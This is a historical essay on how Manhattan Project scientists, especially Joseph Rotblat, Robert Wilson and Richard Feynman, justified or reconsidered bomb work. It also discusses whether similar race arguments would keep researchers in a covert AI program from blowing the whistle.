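# "If we don't, they will": how scientists in national weapons programs justified their work, and whether the same argument would silence AI researchers

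## What does "if we don't, they will" claim, and where did it come from?

Scientists who build weapons in secret for a government have often defended the work by saying that an enemy would otherwise get the weapon first. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case. Joseph Rotblat gave one of the plainest statements of this argument. He was a Polish physicist who started bomb research in England in 1939, joined the American project in 1944, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

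In February 1939, while still in Poland, Rotblat saw that a bomb might be possible. His experiments showed that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split more nuclei, and he calculated that the whole chain reaction could take less than a microsecond, fast enough to cause an explosion. He tried to put the idea out of his mind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled thinking that weapons were not a scientist's job. But German physicists had done much of the earlier work, and he could not count on them to share his scruples. He also thought that if Hitler won the war, the ideals that kept him from working on a bomb would perish.

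That August, Rotblat, by then on a fellowship in Liverpool, went back to Poland and asked his former teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, what he should do. Wertenstein found no mistake in the physics. He said he would never do such work himself, but he would not advise Rotblat. Rotblat returned to Liverpool two days before the war began. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and "My scruples were finally overcome," Rotblat (1985) wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project*. He took a research plan to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, whom he worked under in Liverpool.

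Rotblat worked on the bomb because he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using one was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He thought having the bomb would be enough, and never imagined dropping it, even on Germans. By 1985 he thought this reasoning foolish, since Hitler in his bunker would probably have ordered the destruction of London regardless of the retaliation.

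Rotblat gave these accounts more than forty years after the events they describe. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that for a long time he had not wanted to discuss the matter, and that he wrote the 1985 article only because an editor pressed him. His accounts agree on the order of events (months of worry, then an argument, then the work), but they all rely on his memory of his own thinking.

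### Two arguments that sound alike

Rotblat's reasoning is an instance of the rival-threat argument, that a state must build something dangerous because a rival state will otherwise have it first or alone. The argument requires a rival able and willing to build the thing, a judgment that the rival's monopoly would be worse than the alternative, and some reason to think that the state's own program would prevent that monopoly. It doesn't specify what the weapon is for. Rotblat wanted a deterrent, but someone else could accept every step and want the bomb in order to win the war.

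The same argument is now made about artificial intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the AI version in order to dispute it. In that version, the fear is that a rival will gain a monopoly on AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, and the urgency depends on what the rival plans to do. If China, for example, has no plan to build such systems quickly, the United States has no pressing need to race.

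"If I don't, someone else will" is a different claim, about individuals. In this replaceability argument, my refusal changes nothing because another person would do my part. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish version of a philosophical essay first printed in English in 1975, begins with a scientist who is about to take a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that the country would do better to drop the research, but correctly points out that the laboratory will fill the post whether he accepts or not.

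The argument depends on comparing a worker with whoever would replace them. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job others are competing for. If her replacement would save nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. Similarly, a scientist who refuses a weapons job prevents only the difference between his output and his replacement's. If the replacement would produce more, refusing increases the total. MacAskill discusses a case invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which George, who opposes chemical weapons, learns that the next person in line for a job at a weapons factory would do it with far more zeal. Judged only by the difference he would make, George should take the job. Williams thought George still had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work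 would violate his deepest commitments.

Glover tries to answer the argument by its own standard, consequences, and counts some that it leaves out. A scientist who declines the job can do useful research instead. Refusing on principle also slightly affects what colleagues consider respectable, and lets the scientist criticize the field without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job while believing it wrong, and secretly working slowly, means years of deception that may spread into the rest of the scientist's life. Glover admits that these effects will not always outweigh the reasons to take the job, and they may not for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

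Glover also separates replaceability from a related excuse, that one person's share of a great harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager this time, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The example is relevant to any program that divides its work among thousands of people.

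Weapons scientists can use the rival-threat and replaceability arguments together, but the two are in tension. If the enemy's bomb makes a scientist's work urgent, then refusing to do it would make a difference, which it wouldn't if the scientist were replaceable. The arguments also depend on different evidence. News that the enemy has no program would defeat the rival-threat argument but not the replaceability argument, since the laboratory could still fill the post.

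### Reasons and rationalizations

In 1985 Rotblat called his own case for the bomb a "rationalization". The psychologist Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses the word more strictly, to mean that a person acts and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. Rotblat's argument doesn't fit that definition, because he had it before he began the work.

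Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give a broader definition that can also cover reasoning done in advance. On their definition, a person rationalizes when something that isn't evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads them to favor it and then biases their search for supporting arguments. Their example is a woman who gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill and quickly finds several reasons why the newspaper seller deserves the loss. They propose two tests: whether she would have kept her conclusion without the justification, perhaps by finding a new one, and whether the justification would still have satisfied her if she hadn't already preferred the conclusion.

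The first test is a thought experiment for most people, but weapons scientists sometimes face it in practice, because the rival-threat argument depends on a claim about the rival that can turn out to be false. As a working definition, a rationalization is a justification that does not motivate the conduct it defends, so the conduct continues after the justification fails. By this definition, Rotblat's argument was a reason, not a rationalization, since he resigned from the project when he learned that Germany had given up its own.

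Schwitzgebel and Ellis say their tests can indicate rationalization but can't prove it. A scientist who carries on after the enemy threat has gone may have found a new reason and sincerely believe it. A rationalization can also be a good argument, since a physicist who mainly wants to see the experiment work may still be right about the German threat.

### The bomb project in outline

Just before Christmas 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found that its nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn before fleeing the Nazis, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated the energy released, and Frisch named the process fission.

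Like Rotblat, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in the United States, thought of Hitler at once. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. Einstein wrote that a uranium chain reaction might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that he believed Germany was supporting the research, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010). The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on October 11. Roosevelt worried about the money at first but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. According to Gosling, he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon. The rival-threat argument had thus become a reason for government policy as well as for individual scientists.

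The Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. It cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium and Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, or Met Lab, did the early reactor research. Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. Britain could not afford a full program of its own in wartime and sent scientists, including Rotblat, to the American sites.

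German scientists, according to Gosling, were little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at its beginning, but Allied fears lasted until 1944. The dates that matter most come after that:

- Late 1944: Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission following the armies into Europe, finds evidence that Germany has no bomb within reach.
- December 24, 1944: Rotblat sails for Britain.
- May 8, 1945: Germany's surrender takes effect.
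- June 1945: a Met Lab committee under James Franck argues against a surprise atomic attack on Japan.
- July 16, 1945: Los Alamos scientists test the first bomb in the New Mexico desert.
- July 1945: Szilard circulates a petition to President Harry Truman.
- August 6 and 9, 1945: the United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- August 15, 1945: Japan announces its surrender.

### Exit, internal protest and disclosure

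An insider, someone who works in a program and knows things about it that outsiders don't, can dissent in several ways, with very different effects. Exit is leaving, as Rotblat did. It withdraws one person's labor and need not reveal anything. Internal protest is objecting through official channels. In a petition with seventy signatures, Szilard asked Truman not to use atomic weapons before Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. The petition went up the chain of command but never reached Truman. Disclosure is telling outsiders. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave his photographs and description of the plant to the *Sunday Times* of London.

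One person may move from one form to another. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) draws a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and finds that they tended to turn to more independent, external bodies as their cases went on. At least 87 percent had apparently moral reasons for reporting, often alongside other motives, and only 13 percent reported anonymously. The sample includes only well-known people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others had the same scruples and kept quiet.

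### What a covert AI program would be

Disclosure is the form that other states might come to depend on. In a covert AI program, a state secretly trains or runs AI systems beyond limits it has accepted. No treaty yet sets such limits on the most advanced systems, but researchers have drafted some, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is aimed at AI far more capable than humans. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how the parties could check on one another. The first violator he considers is a government running "a secret Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

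Such a project could leave fewer traces than the original, which needed industrial complexes at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint is chips and the data centers that house them. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight high-end chips' worth of computing to develop. Confirming that an idea works at full scale takes far more computing, which makes detection more likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tracking money and the hundreds to thousands of people with the relevant skills. Satellites can help find data centers, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concedes that well-secured sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden would be hard to detect.

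Someone inside a covert project can report it without satellite surveillance. Scher lists eight measures against such projects in rough order of priority, and whistleblowing comes first. He proposes anonymous channels, cash rewards modeled on American securities law, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing depends on human researchers doing enough of the work to know about the project, but Scher expects AI systems to take over much of that work.

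It also presumes that they would want to speak. The draft agreement suggests they might, because people working on a secret violation may themselves be afraid of what they are building. But a government with a hidden program could tell them that the rival is cheating too and that their program is the defense, and mutual suspicion would make this easy to believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that reasoning of this kind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were to lag behind. The same reasoning might also keep safety-minded researchers working and silent, and the record of the weapons programs is the nearest thing there is to evidence on whether it would.

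## Why did almost everyone keep building the bomb after the German threat had gone?

Scientists who joined the bomb project to beat Germany lost that reason at different times, depending on what their superiors knew and chose to tell them. Almost all of them kept working on the bomb afterward.

### What people knew about Germany

Fear of a German bomb peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists were as able and well informed as his own. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but adds that it helped Compton argue for speeding up the American work.

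By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. Its officers could easily account for the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and they saw no industrial-scale construction. Groves wasn't satisfied. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior officer in Washington, that the Allies could not "safely disregard" a German weapon until they had explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material. No spy could have proved that a German program didn't exist, so a cautious general could treat the question as unsettled for as long as he liked. Others in Washington worried less. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

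In late November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, reported that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Historians disagree about how soon Groves was convinced. Wellerstein thinks he kept some doubt until the Allies seized the German laboratories and scientists in the spring. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, says in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves was convinced by the end of November or the beginning of December and tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. Norris adds that Goudsmit probably passed on some of the news when he returned, but that it is unclear how soon and how widely the scientists heard.

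Most of the workforce knew too little about the project to reconsider working on it. Even some physicists arrived knowing very little. Murray Peshkin, then a student, recalled in an interview with the Nuclear Museum that a professor recommended a secret project where he could use his training, but would tell him almost nothing else. The Army then drafted him and pulled him out of basic training to go there, and as a soldier he could not have resigned.

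The news about Germany spread unevenly among the scientists who understood the purpose of the work. Rotblat heard it from Chadwick before the end of 1944. Robert Wilson, who headed the Research Division at Los Alamos, said that he and his colleagues understood only "at the end of the war" how little the Germans had achieved. James Franck's committee in Chicago wrote in June 1945 (reprinted by the Grimm Gallery) that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the European war. Anyone who kept working that winter may therefore still have believed they were racing Germany.

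When Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, everyone on the project knew the German threat had gone. The first test was still ten weeks away, and the bombing of Hiroshima three months away. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist on the project and Robert's younger brother, recalled in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that most of the fervor for the bomb had come from hatred of fascism. Yet when Germany surrendered, he said, "nobody slowed up one little bit."

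### From Germany to Japan to the Soviet Union

The government had never relied on the German threat alone. In a March 1942 memo, Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that using atomic bombs successfully might decide the war, and that it would be very serious if the enemy got them first (quoted in Makhijani, *"Always" the target?*, 1995). Only the second reason depended on a German bomb program, and it was the one that had brought most of the scientists into the project.

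On May 5, 1943, the committee of officers and advisers that oversaw the project discussed where to use the first bomb. Most seemed to favor a Japanese fleet in the Pacific harbor of Truk. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo, but others pointed out that a bomb that failed to explode should land in water too deep for easy salvage. They chose the Japanese as the target because the Germans would be more likely to learn something from a dud. Fear of German physicists had started the project, and now it was a reason to aim the bomb at Japan. Later that year the project chose to carry the bomb on the B-29, an aircraft the Army never intended for Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration." On April 23, 1945, Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to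 be Japan."

"Always" is probably too strong. Makhijani calls the 1943 discussion a blue-sky exercise, since nobody then could say when the bomb would be ready or where the war would stand. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports that Groves recalled Roosevelt saying on December 30, 1944, with the Allies stalled in the Battle of the Bulge, that he was willing to use the bomb on Germany if that was needed to make it surrender.

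The scientists knew nothing of these discussions. Half a century later, Makhijani asked several of them about the 1943 minutes. Hans Bethe, who had run the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, was amazed and said he had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, and David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant, had thought the same.

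*Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes a note by Groves that gives the clearest evidence of what officials thought Germany's defeat would change. On March 27, 1945, the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves had heard of no one, and said that flinching would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized or even permitted the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would take away "the race element," but that the work would still have to continue.

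In his memoir, excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2025), Groves dated Patterson's question to after the German surrender. The note dates it six weeks earlier, when the project's leaders could still have told the scientists that the race was ending. Groves also explained where the necessity came from, writing that the government became more and more committed to using the bomb as it put in more money and effort. He insisted that the decision to make an all-out effort had rested on using the weapon to end the war, whatever people said about Hitler.

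Groves was already thinking beyond the war with Japan. In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated April 23, he wrote that the bomb should win the war sooner and save American lives, and that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. He didn't name a rival in that passage, but in an interview with Fred Freed (1963) he said that almost from the start he had guarded the project's secrets from the Soviet Union as well as from Germany and Japan, because he regarded it as a future enemy. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Only Rotblat reported the remark, and Wellerstein finds it plausible but a little "too perfect." Leo Szilard similarly recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him in the spring of 1945 that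 having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable.

By 1945 both the enemy and the argument for building the bomb had changed. The danger in 1939 was that a rival would be the only country with the bomb, but now the United States was about to be the only one, and the aim was to stay ahead. Although the argument was still about a dangerous rival, a scientist who had joined to prevent a monopoly could hardly treat it as the same reason.

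### The reasons colleagues gave

Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had joined because of Germany did not leave when he did. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, lists the answers he collected. He heard some before he announced his departure, which the authorities then forbade him to discuss, and others much later. The most common answer was curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others accepted that ending the war with Japan quickly would save many American lives, and meant to work against any further use of the bomb once there was peace. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers.

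Rotblat considered all of these people a minority, the scientists with a social conscience. He wrote that the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

This is one man's recollection of what people chose to tell him. He gave no names or numbers and had spent less than a year at Los Alamos, so his claim about the majority is an impression. In the answers he reported, the curious scientists put off the moral question until after the test, and those thinking of American lives put it off until after the war. By either date the bomb would exist, and it would be too late to refuse to build it.

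Robert Oppenheimer gave a partly overlapping list of reasons in a speech to the Los Alamos scientists on November 2, 1945, which the Nuclear Museum prints. He cited the concern that the enemy might get the bomb first and the feeling, very strong early on, that without it the war might be very long or even impossible to win. Both "wore off a little" once it was clear that the war would be won anyway. Some people had come out of curiosity or a sense of adventure. Others argued that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it while the horror of war was fresh, or that the United States was the country where developing atomic weapons was least likely to end in disaster. Oppenheimer thought he had said all of these things himself at one time or another. He didn't mention careers, but a director addressing his own staff after a success was unlikely to bring them up.

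### Robert Wilson's meeting

At least one group at Los Alamos did ask whether to continue. Early in 1945 Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget." "Gadget" was the laboratory's name for the bomb.

In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson said that Oppenheimer called him in and warned that the meeting would get him into trouble with the Army's security officers. Wilson answered that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. He remembered about twenty people meeting in a very cold building, some time between January and April. In *Day After Trinity* he put the number at thirty to fifty. In both accounts, he said they discussed whether to keep working on the bomb when the war in Europe was as good as won.

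Oppenheimer came to the meeting and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and argued that they should not plan the peace without knowing that atomic bombs were possible. Wilson and his colleagues also suspected that the military would try to keep an undemonstrated bomb secret after the war, and they assumed that other countries could build one too. The scientists at the meeting concluded that they should go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could, so that the world would know about the weapon before it organized the peace.

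This was a serious argument, and it did not depend on having an enemy. But it justified only a demonstration, which Wilson himself favored, and only before the United Nations Charter was signed. The delegates signed it on June 26, 1945, three weeks before the first test on July 16. The scientists kept working after their new reason no longer applied, as they had after the German surrender. In 1982, describing how the meeting reached its conclusion, Wilson called the argument "the rationalization."

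He came to regret staying. In the film he said he would like to think that he would have reconsidered and left when Germany was defeated. Given everything he believed before, during and after the war, he could not understand why he hadn't. Leaving "simply was not in the air," he said, and he knew of no one who had suggested it or done it. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that he had called a meeting to ask whether the work should go on. Perhaps people found it easier to imagine the laboratory stopping than to imagine resigning from it. Rotblat had in fact left, but he was under orders not to explain why and didn't publish his reasons until 1985.

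### What kept them working

The laboratory was at its busiest just as the German threat disappeared. Thorpe (2006), in *Oppenheimer*, traces this to a problem with the plutonium weapon. By early summer 1944 Los Alamos had a delivery schedule for plutonium and expected enough for a weapon by the summer of 1945. Then, in tests that ran until July, the physicist Emilio Segrè found that plutonium from a reactor gave off far more neutrons than the earlier laboratory samples. The planned weapon worked like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another, and the extra neutrons would have started the chain reaction too soon. Oppenheimer stopped work on that design and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides at once. He created two new divisions for it, and a year later their work took up almost 35 percent of the laboratory's staff.

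From then on, the output of the uranium and plutonium factories determined the pace of the work. Group leaders had to report regularly on their progress and schedules. Seth Neddermeyer, who had led the early work on implosion, lost control of it because he ran it like ordinary research. One of his group remembered the attitude of George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who took over, as "We can't afford to have somebody who takes time." The staff were four months into this effort when Goudsmit reported on Germany in November. Soon afterwards, according to *Day After Trinity*, they began working six-day weeks. Wilson said he worked almost every night until he nearly dropped, and that it was very hard "to stop and think."

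Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, described the effect more bluntly in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 BBC interview. He said he had joined to protect civilization, because he knew of nothing to suggest that the Germans couldn't build a bomb if the Americans could. He went wrong, "immorally I would say," by forgetting that reason. He said it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated: "I simply didn't think, okay?"

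The German threat really did move Feynman to join, but it played no part in his staying, so his case is hard to classify as either a reason or a rationalization. If others were like him, people can sincerely believe an argument when they sign up and still be working a year later for other reasons. The testimony is biased, however, because Feynman and Wilson were reproaching themselves more than thirty years later, and people who felt no regret had less cause to explain why they hadn't stopped.

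Officials were under pressure too. Byrnes warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism." Jack Madigan of the War Department joked that Congress would investigate nothing if the project succeeded, and nothing else if it failed. Makhijani takes such fears as a sign that the project had momentum of its own by then. These fears help explain why Groves and his superiors wouldn't stop, but they explain less about the physicists in the Theoretical Division, who had little to fear from a congressional committee.

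Secrecy explains part of the delay. It kept the news about Germany from many people over the winter, and it hid the discussions of Japanese targets and the only resignation on principle. It can't explain the months after May 8, when everybody knew that Germany was beaten. It also didn't prevent all discussion, since Wilson advertised his meeting on posters and held it despite a warning.

Oppenheimer's personal authority may have mattered more at that meeting than any security rule. Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, study his charisma, in the sociologist Max Weber's sense of authority based on a person's exceptional gifts rather than an office. Los Alamos was part army base, part university and part mountain resort, and its residents were often unsure how to behave. Thorpe and Shapin argue that Oppenheimer personally settled much of this uncertainty by vouching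 for the laboratory as an open community of equals and coming to embody it. Wilson said that he was "soon caught up by the Oppenheimer charisma" and called Oppenheimer "our leader in every respect."

If this is right, Oppenheimer didn't need to forbid Wilson's meeting. He showed by attending that scientists could debate such questions at the laboratory, and then he won the debate. But the praise for his leadership came mainly from physicists, and Thorpe and Shapin note that not everyone else at Los Alamos agreed. His charm could also have had little effect on the workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford, who kept working too.

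The Met Lab in Chicago is a rough comparison for Los Alamos. Its scientists had feared Germany just as much, and the Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. They organized seminars anyway and went on to write the Franck Report. Byers notes that they had solved their main problems by then and were working at a gentler pace. This supports the idea that people at Los Alamos were too busy to reconsider, although the presence of Szilard and Franck in Chicago, and the absence of Oppenheimer, may also explain the difference.

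The simplest explanation is that the United States was still at war with Japan. American planners expected to use more than 1.5 million men in the final assault, beginning with a landing on the island of Kyushu on November 1, 1945. Even without seeing those plans, people at Los Alamos knew that Americans were dying in the Pacific, where the fighting on Okinawa lasted into June. Françoise Ulam, who lived at Los Alamos with her husband, the mathematician Stan Ulam, wanted the bomb test to succeed because it would help end the war. For people who thought like this, the war with Japan had been a reason to build the bomb since Pearl Harbor, and it remained one after Germany surrendered.

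The case for using the bomb on Japan wasn't a version of "if we don't, they will." According to Byers, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make atomic bombs, so the case would have been no stronger or weaker if no other country had ever studied fission. It is one of the answers Rotblat collected, but it is uncertain how many scientists it moved. Robert Oppenheimer's list also included the fear that the war would be very hard to win without the bomb, but by his account that fear faded as victory became certain. Frank Oppenheimer denied that they had kept working because of Japan. He said that "the machinery had caught us in its trap" and that they were anxious to see the thing go.

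By the spring of 1945 the scientists knew that Japan was the likely target, and Wilson could not think of one who left. Makhijani asks how many would have quit if they had known this in 1943. Nobody can say, because they had done less work by then and feared Hitler more, so they might have reacted differently.

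## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave, and was he alone?

Rotblat left Los Alamos on December 8, 1944, five months before Germany surrendered. Almost everything known about his reasons comes from him, mainly from his 1985 article and later interviews. His biographer thinks the real story was more complicated.

### Rotblat's own account

In March 1944, soon after he arrived at Los Alamos, Rotblat was living with the family of James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there. General Groves often came to dinner when he visited the laboratory. At one dinner, Rotblat wrote, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt the remark as a betrayal of an ally. In his Nuclear Museum interview, he recalled that he was too stunned to answer and that Chadwick, who seldom said much, let the subject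 pass. Rotblat thought he might have told one colleague, the physicist Martin Deutsch, about the remark.

Rotblat didn't always quote Groves in the same words. In 1989 he quoted Groves as calling this "one purpose" of the project. In a version quoted in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012), it was "the whole purpose," and Rotblat said he still remembered the words. The first wording leaves room for beating Germany as another purpose, while the second would mean the scientists had been working under a false belief from the start. The first fits Groves better, since he treated the Soviet Union as a future enemy from early on but also worried about a German bomb well into 1944.

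Rotblat had thought only about stopping Germany until he talked with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who advised the project. Their conversations made him more uneasy. Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb and invite them to help control it. Rotblat dated these talks to May and June 1944 in an interview Spencer published as *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*.

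He was also losing his fear of a German bomb. At Los Alamos he saw how much the Americans were spending and how far they still had to go, and he doubted that Germany could do the same in the middle of a war. He told the National Security Archive that he stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. Intelligence officers had also noticed strange construction on the Normandy and Belgian coasts, and suspected that the Germans meant to fire radioactive material at London. Chadwick asked Rotblat to check, and he calculated that the Germans could not make enough of it to do real damage.

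Then Chadwick, who had moved to Washington, told Rotblat during a visit that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat placed this conversation in October 1944. The historian Martin Sherwin, who interviewed him in 1989, objected that the Alsos mission had not yet found its evidence. Rotblat was sure of the date and said that intelligence had known something earlier. This is plausible, since British intelligence had largely dismissed the German program by the end of 1943. The Department of Energy's profile *Joseph Rotblat* puts the conversation in November. A few days after the conversation, Rotblat told Chadwick that he wanted to leave.

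In e-mails to a contributor to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat said that Groves's remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany made him decide to go. Popular versions of the story often give the two equal weight, but the dates support Rotblat's account. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Groves's biographer Stan Norris uses the general's appointment book to place the dinner most likely between March 25 and 29, and points out that Rotblat then stayed for another eight months.

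### The dossier and the cover story

Chadwick was unhappy about the request and warned that it would cause "a great deal of unpleasantness with the Americans." He took the matter to Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Poland and parachute into the Soviet-held part with the secrets of the bomb. Army agents had been following Rotblat for months.

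The dossier was built on a real breach of security rules, because Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* identifies her as Elspeth Bobbs. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* quotes an unpublished article in which Rotblat said that he and the woman had discussed literature, the war and his plans to return to Poland, but never the bomb. He suspected that a janitor who knew little English had overheard them and invented the rest. The agents had recorded dates and places, and Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British mission, was passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and nobody at Los Alamos had noticed.

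De Silva still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The Men Who Said No, the authorities threatened to arrest him if he did, and let him go only on condition that he made no contact with his colleagues on the project. Chadwick suggested that Rotblat say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat later called this cover story "partly true." His colleagues gave him a farewell party.

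On the way home he stayed with the Chadwicks in Washington. He had packed his research notes, letters and other records in a box his assistant had made, and Chadwick helped him put it on the train to New York. When Rotblat arrived a few hours later, the box was gone. Some people suspect de Silva took it to keep the papers from the Soviets. But *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds papers in Rotblat's archive that are inconsistent with parts of his account. The archive also holds many of his Los Alamos papers, which is odd if he lost "all my documents" on the train. None of this bears directly on why he left, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details of a story he first published forty years later.

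### Was he pushed?

When Rotblat first told the story of why he left, he warned that he had omitted personal matters and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant." His biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks they were very important. In 2012, Wellerstein heard Brown argue at a public session that Rotblat had been pushed out of the project rather than simply leaving it.

Brown's case begins with Rotblat's citizenship. Chadwick had told Rotblat that the 1943 agreement between Britain and the United States admitted only British subjects to the British team. Refugees such as Otto Frisch and Fuchs became British almost immediately, but Rotblat refused because he meant to return to Poland after the war. Groves made an exception for him at Chadwick's request, after interviewing him in person. Groves was careful because he didn't want people to take what they knew about the bomb to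 other countries after the war.

A dispute about French scientists then made the exception awkward. At British insistence, Groves had let several of them work on the project in Canada. After the Germans were driven out of France, the scientists wanted to go to Paris to see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves's objections led to a diplomatic row between the British and American governments. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing everyone who wasn't British from his mission, including Rotblat.

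This gives Chadwick a motive, but Wellerstein dates the dispute to December 1944, and Rotblat left Los Alamos on the 8th of that month. If Rotblat had asked to go in October or November, as he said, the dispute can't have prompted his request. It could still explain why Chadwick agreed to a request he disliked. Brown's version would be stronger if Rotblat remembered the request as earlier than it was, which is possible after forty years.

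Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, according to a letter quoted in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025). Rotblat knew more about the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, than anyone then in England, and he had "a mass of information" about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago. Chadwick wanted him to revive the Liverpool department and collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home. So Rotblat left the American bomb project but stayed in nuclear physics. For several years after the war, according to Brown, he taught the subject to people he knew would work on the British atomic program. He did not take up his post in medical physics until 1950.

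The cover story may have been partly true, because Rotblat also had his wife, Tola, to think about. Her last letter to him dated from the first months of the war, and he did not learn until March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp. By late 1944, when he was losing his reason to stay in New Mexico, the Red Army held part of Poland, which gave him more reason to be in Europe.

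Brown's latest view is that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble." That seems about right, since Rotblat could have left because of the German news and also wanted to look for his wife, while his superior found it convenient to let him go. These other circumstances make him a weaker test case. He looks like the rare scientist who stopped when his argument for the work stopped being true, but nobody can say whether he would have done so if everything else had favored staying.

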